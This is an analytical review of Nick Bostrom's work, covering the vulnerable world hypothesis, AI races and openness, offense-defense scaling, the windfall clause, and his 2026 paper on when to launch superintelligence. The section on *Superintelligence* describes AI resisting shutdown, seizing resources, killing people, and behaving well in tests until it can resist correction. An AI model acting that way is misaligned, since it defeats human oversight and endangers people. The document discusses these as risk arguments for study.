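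Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about terrorists, but the possibility matters because Bostrom, in his case for policing, assumes that some people will always want destruction and says little about why.

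The evidence that a black ball exists is also thin. Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which we are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger governance. People have invented many things without destroying civilization, which gives this some support.

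But future inventions may differ from past ones. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin oxide coating. Fire is unknown there. Once the inhabitants understand enough chemistry, someone can make a little oxygen and ignite the sand with a strong spark, and the fire spreads across the planet. Their long safe history would have given them almost no evidence of this danger. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but not that ours is likely to be. The hypothesis also sets no time limit, so no period of safety could refute it. For policy, it is more useful to ask how close particular technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are to meeting Bostrom's definition.

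Ćirković would investigate this directly by mapping which technologies lead to which others, to find the black balls before anyone draws them. A good map would help regulators, but it would also show attackers where to look. Nielsen recounts how the bomb designer Ted Taylor said in a published interview how simple a crude nuclear bomb could be but withheld the details. Another physicist then worked out a design.

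Tabarrok proposes protective technology as an alternative to surveillance. Vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered virus without anyone monitoring the population. He argues that faster progress would make the world safer because it shortens the time between the appearance of a danger and the defence against it. If a weapon arrives ten years before its defence, doubling the pace of research cuts the gap to five years.

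Commenters on the essay point out, however, that a defence must be deployed as well as invented. One person needs to release a virus only once, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Faster research also gives governments less time to prepare for each new danger. Tabarrok replies that a defence counts as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon. This keeps his definition consistent, but gives no reason to think that such defences will usually exist.

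Protective technology still weakens Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom is right that no single vaccine or shelter protects against every possible invention, but neither does surveillance. If the most likely black balls are pathogens, good defences against disease could remove much of the danger with far less political risk. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives another reason to invest in resilience: technological complexity can make societies fragile, which could itself lead to catastrophe.

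*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Sandberg, treats resilience as the last of three defences. Humanity can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough for some people to survive it. Extinction requires all three defences to fail, so halving the chance that one of them fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, halves the risk of extinction. The paper recommends investing significantly in all three.

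### AI races, openness and services

Bostrom's paper also mentions AI as a possible Type-2a vulnerability. In a race to build superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a less careful rival. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examines how publishing research would affect such a race.

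Bostrom thinks openness in AI development is mostly beneficial in the near term, because many people can use software and ideas that cost almost nothing to copy. Later on, publishing source code and scientific results could help rivals catch up. For example, a developer with a year's lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but if openness cuts the lead to two months, it would lose the race by doing the same safety work. Sharing safety techniques and goals seems good to Bostrom both now and later. He also sees an advantage in sharing capabilities, because it makes it harder for one group to monopolize advanced AI.

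Leads have become short. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models overall. This fits Bostrom's concern about small leads, but it doesn't show how much of the catching up is due to openness, or whether developers have done less safety work because their leads are short.

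Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* questions whether the race has to end with one powerful agent. Drexler expects advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, such as translating text, designing a machine or writing a program. Each would do a limited task with limited time and resources. Some would help develop new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single system pursuing a long-term goal. People could test the services separately and use some to check the work of others. According to the CORDIS report on the project, a workshop on aligning advanced AI with human values supplemented this study.

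Drexler claims only that people can get very general capabilities without building one unified agent, not that agents are impossible. Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies will have a reason to build agents anyway, because systems that can act and choose what to learn will often be more useful than systems that only answer questions.

Developments since then partly support both writers. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an Anthropic product in which a lead agent divides a question among several others. The product scored about 90% higher than a single agent on the company's internal research test. The division of labour resembles Drexler's services, but general-purpose models acting as agents do each part, so splitting up the work doesn't remove the need to make agents safe.

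### Attack and defence

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, for example because AI makes each side's work cheaper. They find that in simple models of cyberattacks and land invasions, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each side has the same probability p of finding any given flaw. Defenders repair what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. The expected number is

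100 × p × (1 − p)

If each side finds 1% of the flaws, attackers can expect about one they can use. At 50% they can expect 25, and at 99% about one again, because the defenders have repaired nearly everything. Similarly, a small army leaves gaps along a border that a large enough one can close.

For Bostrom's hypothesis, this means that a technology that helps attackers at first need not leave the world permanently vulnerable. The result depends on defenders being able to find and repair nearly all the flaws in time. If programmers keep adding new flaws, or users are slow to install repairs, the period that favours attackers could last much longer. The model also gives little reason for reassurance about weapons that would be devastating if used successfully even once.

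### Policy goals and the windfall clause

Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn's *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* (2020) returns to the project's problem of moral disagreement. Its subtitle is "A Vector Field Approach". In mathematics, a vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Here, each point is a political or ethical position that someone might already hold, and the arrow shows how the prospect of superintelligence should change it. People can therefore agree on the direction of change even if they disagree about where to start or finish.

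Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that superintelligence strengthens the case for sharing benefits widely, because it might expose everyone to danger while creating enormous wealth. If one voter thinks rich countries should give 0.5% of their income to poor ones and another thinks they should give 5%, the argument implies that both should move towards more generosity. Their other goals include avoiding catastrophic failures of coordination and preventing the mistreatment of digital minds. This approach helps people find common ground, but it doesn't establish how far anyone should move or how to choose between conflicting goals, such as developing AI quickly to gain its benefits and slowly to make it safe.

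*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, turns the goal of sharing the benefits into a contract. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to the world economy. The rate would rise with profits, as in an income tax. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion and a company makes $5 trillion in a year. With illustrative rates, its payment would be:

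| Part of the profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| Next $900 billion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
| Next $4 trillion | 1% to 5% | 20% | $800 billion |
| Total: $5 trillion | 5% | 16.2% overall | $809 billion |

A company that made $80 billion would pay nothing. Signing early should cost companies little, because most will never make enough profit to owe anything, and it might earn them goodwill from the public and their employees. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that American corporate law would allow directors to make the promise. Enforcing it would be harder, because a company that earned 5% of world output could afford to fight the contract in court for years, move its profits to a subsidiary outside the agreement, or lobby governments to cancel it. The clause would be most reliable if courts and governments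 remained strong enough to enforce it against such a company.

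## Bostrom's views on the risk from superintelligence, 2014 to 2026

In *Superintelligence* (2014), published the year before the ERC announced its grant, Bostrom argued that people might not survive the arrival of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The windfall clause would matter only if people survived that arrival.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

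The argument rests on two claims about motivation that Bostrom had set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine could plan brilliantly and want only to make paperclips. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. The paperclip machine will make more paperclips if it stays switched on, keeps its goal, and acquires more intelligence, better technology and more resources. People might try to switch it off, and they use land and energy that it could turn into paperclips. It could therefore have a reason to kill them without hating them.

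The book also claims that an AI that can improve its own design might go from roughly human to far superhuman ability so quickly that nobody else could catch up or stop it. Tests beforehand might reveal nothing, because a system that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concludes that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome". This describes what could easily happen if developers took no special care, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of doom.

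The weakest step in Bostrom's argument is the one from what is possible to what is likely. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds could exist, not how often a given way of training AI would produce a dangerous one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, complained in 2026 that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such tidy stories turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei should then explain why this one would turn out wrong in humanity's favour. Bostrom's argument gives developers a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't quantify the risk.

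In the book's last sentence, Bostrom calls reducing existential risk part of "our principal moral priority (at least from an impersonal and secular perspective)". From an impersonal perspective, everyone who might ever live counts, so extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even a very long delay in technology could be worthwhile from this perspective if it made extinction less likely. The qualifier leaves open what people should want if they care only about those already alive.

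Bostrom's public statements during the grant years were consistent with the book. In September 2018, he discussed the risks of advanced AI on the TWIML podcast episode *Anticipating Superintelligence with Nick Bostrom* and pointed out how few resources had gone into making it safe. In his 2017 and 2019 papers, he added the concern that a race could push developers to neglect safety.

### A bet for people now alive

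Twelve years after the book, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) took up the question that the qualifier had left open. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting stance, which counts only effects on particular people, in this case those now alive. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

The paper is partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as others have, because the patient might die on the operating table but will probably die within months without the operation.

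His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Suppose that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

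(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a 90% risk, for example, people could expect 140 years on average, three and a half times what they have now. This average combines a 10% chance of an extremely long life with a 90% chance of immediate death.

The 97% figure depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the cut-off would be 33%. The figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the cut-off falls to about 44%.

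### How long to wait

The choice becomes more realistic when people can delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe. His solution amounts to waiting until that risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

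and then launching. If the starting risk is p₀, this takes ln(p₀/p*)/r years. If the risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, waiting a year cuts it to 47.5% and raises the chance of success from 50% to 52.5%. That is a relative gain of 5%, and only 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so waiting raises life expectancy. The gain from each further year shrinks as the risk falls. Life expectancy is highest, at 774 years, if the launch comes after 8.8 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. By then the risk is 32% and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to 6%, but life expectancy would be only about 507 years, because most of today's population would have died before the launch.

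If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting lowers life expectancy. The first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%, a relative gain of 1%, but 2.5% of people die in that year. Waiting ten years would reduce life expectancy from 700 years to about 606.

Bostrom then adds further considerations. One is discounting, and another is that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. A third is that extra years may have diminishing value: few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. With a starting risk of 50%, his formulas give these best waiting times:

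| Assumptions | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.8 years | No wait |
| 3% discount rate | 15 years | 29 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | No wait |
| As above, and extra years have diminishing value | 9 years | 4 years |

Bostrom concludes that such refinements don't overturn the basic result that the best delays are usually modest. This roughly holds at the faster rate of progress, but at the slower rate the best delay goes from none to 29 years and back to none, depending on how people value time and quality of life. UnPrEDICT had listed discount rates among the ethical parameters that can matter more than unresolved science, as they do in this case.

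The best time also differs from person to person. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone who can expect ten more years of life should want an immediate launch, while someone who can expect sixty should prefer to wait almost 15 years. Bostrom infers that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier.

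One could object that people who reach about seventy have already had a full life and gain little from more years. This view would favour the young and waiting longer for superintelligence. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He notes that many old people value extra years highly even now. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

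### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom next treats the time it takes to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately from any pause between having it and deploying it widely. He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest at the start of the pause, when they can finally study the real system and use it to help with their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

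Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios it is even best to speed up AGI development, because the valuable period of safety research then starts sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being prepared to slow down before full deployment.

He also models safety tests, which let developers launch sooner if a system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the model, a system passes each test with a probability equal to its chance of being safe, so one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. A few tests can expose a very unsafe system, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

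The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes, though he makes it plausible. It also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark mentions the likely criticism that this is like trying to catch a falling knife. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to stop in time.

Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, and the best pause in his models is often longer. A longer pause would require an agreement between rivals or government action, and he considers both riskier. A government moratorium that exempted national security could move AI work into the military. An international ban could push it into secret programmes,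 or last so long that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Computer hardware might also keep improving during a ban, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended.

Bostrom also warns that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. In the vulnerable world paper, he was willing to consider accepting that danger to prevent the devastation of civilization. His reluctance here makes more sense on a person-affecting stance, since people whom superintelligence might have saved would also die during a pause. He says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

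### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the paper leaves out future people. Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, was shocked that a founder of longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions) would analyse extinction without taking that view. Online commenters added that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality.

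The omission greatly changes the answer. In the case where waiting 8.8 years is best, the risk at launch is 32%. If the only goal were for humanity to survive, the only reason not to wait longer would be the chance that something else causes extinction first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 64 years, and the risk at launch falls to 2%. Even limited concern for the future lengthens the wait. One commenter suggested considering people who would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the same case, they would wait almost 22 years, which cuts the risk to about 16%.

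Bostrom replied to commenters that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a voice in a "moral parliament" like the one he proposed in 2009, and that working out what each view implies is normal philosophical practice. He had spent much of his career doing this for the impersonal view. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it limits what anyone can conclude from it. A parliament with delegates for both views would presumably settle on a wait of between 9 and 64 years, and the paper doesn't help to choose within that range.

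He also argued that the stance matches how governments behave better than the impersonal view does, since they spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His critics agreed that people care less about future generations, but pointed out that this is very different from not caring whether future generations exist.

Another commenter objected to how the model treats who bears the risk. A 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same life expectancy as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter argued that almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but that anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to the first because some people survive. The first option must therefore be at least as bad, the commenter concluded.

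Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery in which some die and others live for centuries has very unequal results. These distinctions are reasonable, but they rest on moral considerations that the models leave out, and some of these could also count against launching. For example, if it matters how people die, it may also matter whether a company exposes billions of people to a 32% risk of death without asking them.

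Häggström separately objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. When a commenter complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform that decision whoever makes it. But a heart patient risks only their own life. The old and the young have different interests in when superintelligence is built, so somebody would have to choose between them, and the surgery comparison doesn't show who that should be.

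Several commenters asked why Bostrom's model treats superintelligence as nearly the only way to escape ageing. Bostrom considers the possibility that a medical breakthrough comes first and finds that it would justify a longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He agreed with the commenters that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for existing people, and noted that progress has been slow so far.

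Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer lets readers take away a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. When a commenter raised the same worry, Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper in this way and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message". This soon happened when Clark's newsletter covered the paper in February 2026 under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

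### Whether Bostrom changed his mind

Well before the 2026 paper, some people suspected that Bostrom had changed his mind. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* is about how people could find meaning in a world where AI has solved most practical problems. In July 2024 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed him for the NonZero Newsletter, with a segment titled "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" Häggström found hints of the new position in an interview Bostrom gave in October 2025 and reads the 2026 paper as an argument for acceleration.

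Bostrom had already expressed concern for people who will die of old age in *The Case Against Aging* (2000), a script for BBC television. He asked viewers whether they would "perish on the threshold" of an era of much longer lives. In the 2026 paper, he considers this concern together with the risk he described in 2014.

Bostrom has also continued to support slowing down at the right moment. In a reply to commenters on the 2026 paper, he wrote that if there is a pause, it may be best for it to come as late as possible, partly because AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine in the meantime. Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his July 2026 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, reports that he thinks a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, but doubts that companies would slow down voluntarily. That month, 1,386 employees of leading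 AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Such tools would help with the late pause Bostrom favours, since competition makes it hard for any one company to stop alone.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't retract the argument of *Superintelligence* or claim that catastrophe has become unlikely. It treats the probability as unknown and considers values up to 99%. Bostrom has changed whose interests he analyses, and his practical advice has changed too. He presents moving quickly towards AGI, even if a pause follows, as the possible practical upshot of an analysis that leaves out future generations, whom he once put first. It is therefore fair to say that he now makes a case for acceleration, but not that he has stopped believing in the danger.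 His overall view of the best timing remains unclear. He had planned to repeat the analysis from the impersonal perspective, but has said that he might never do so.
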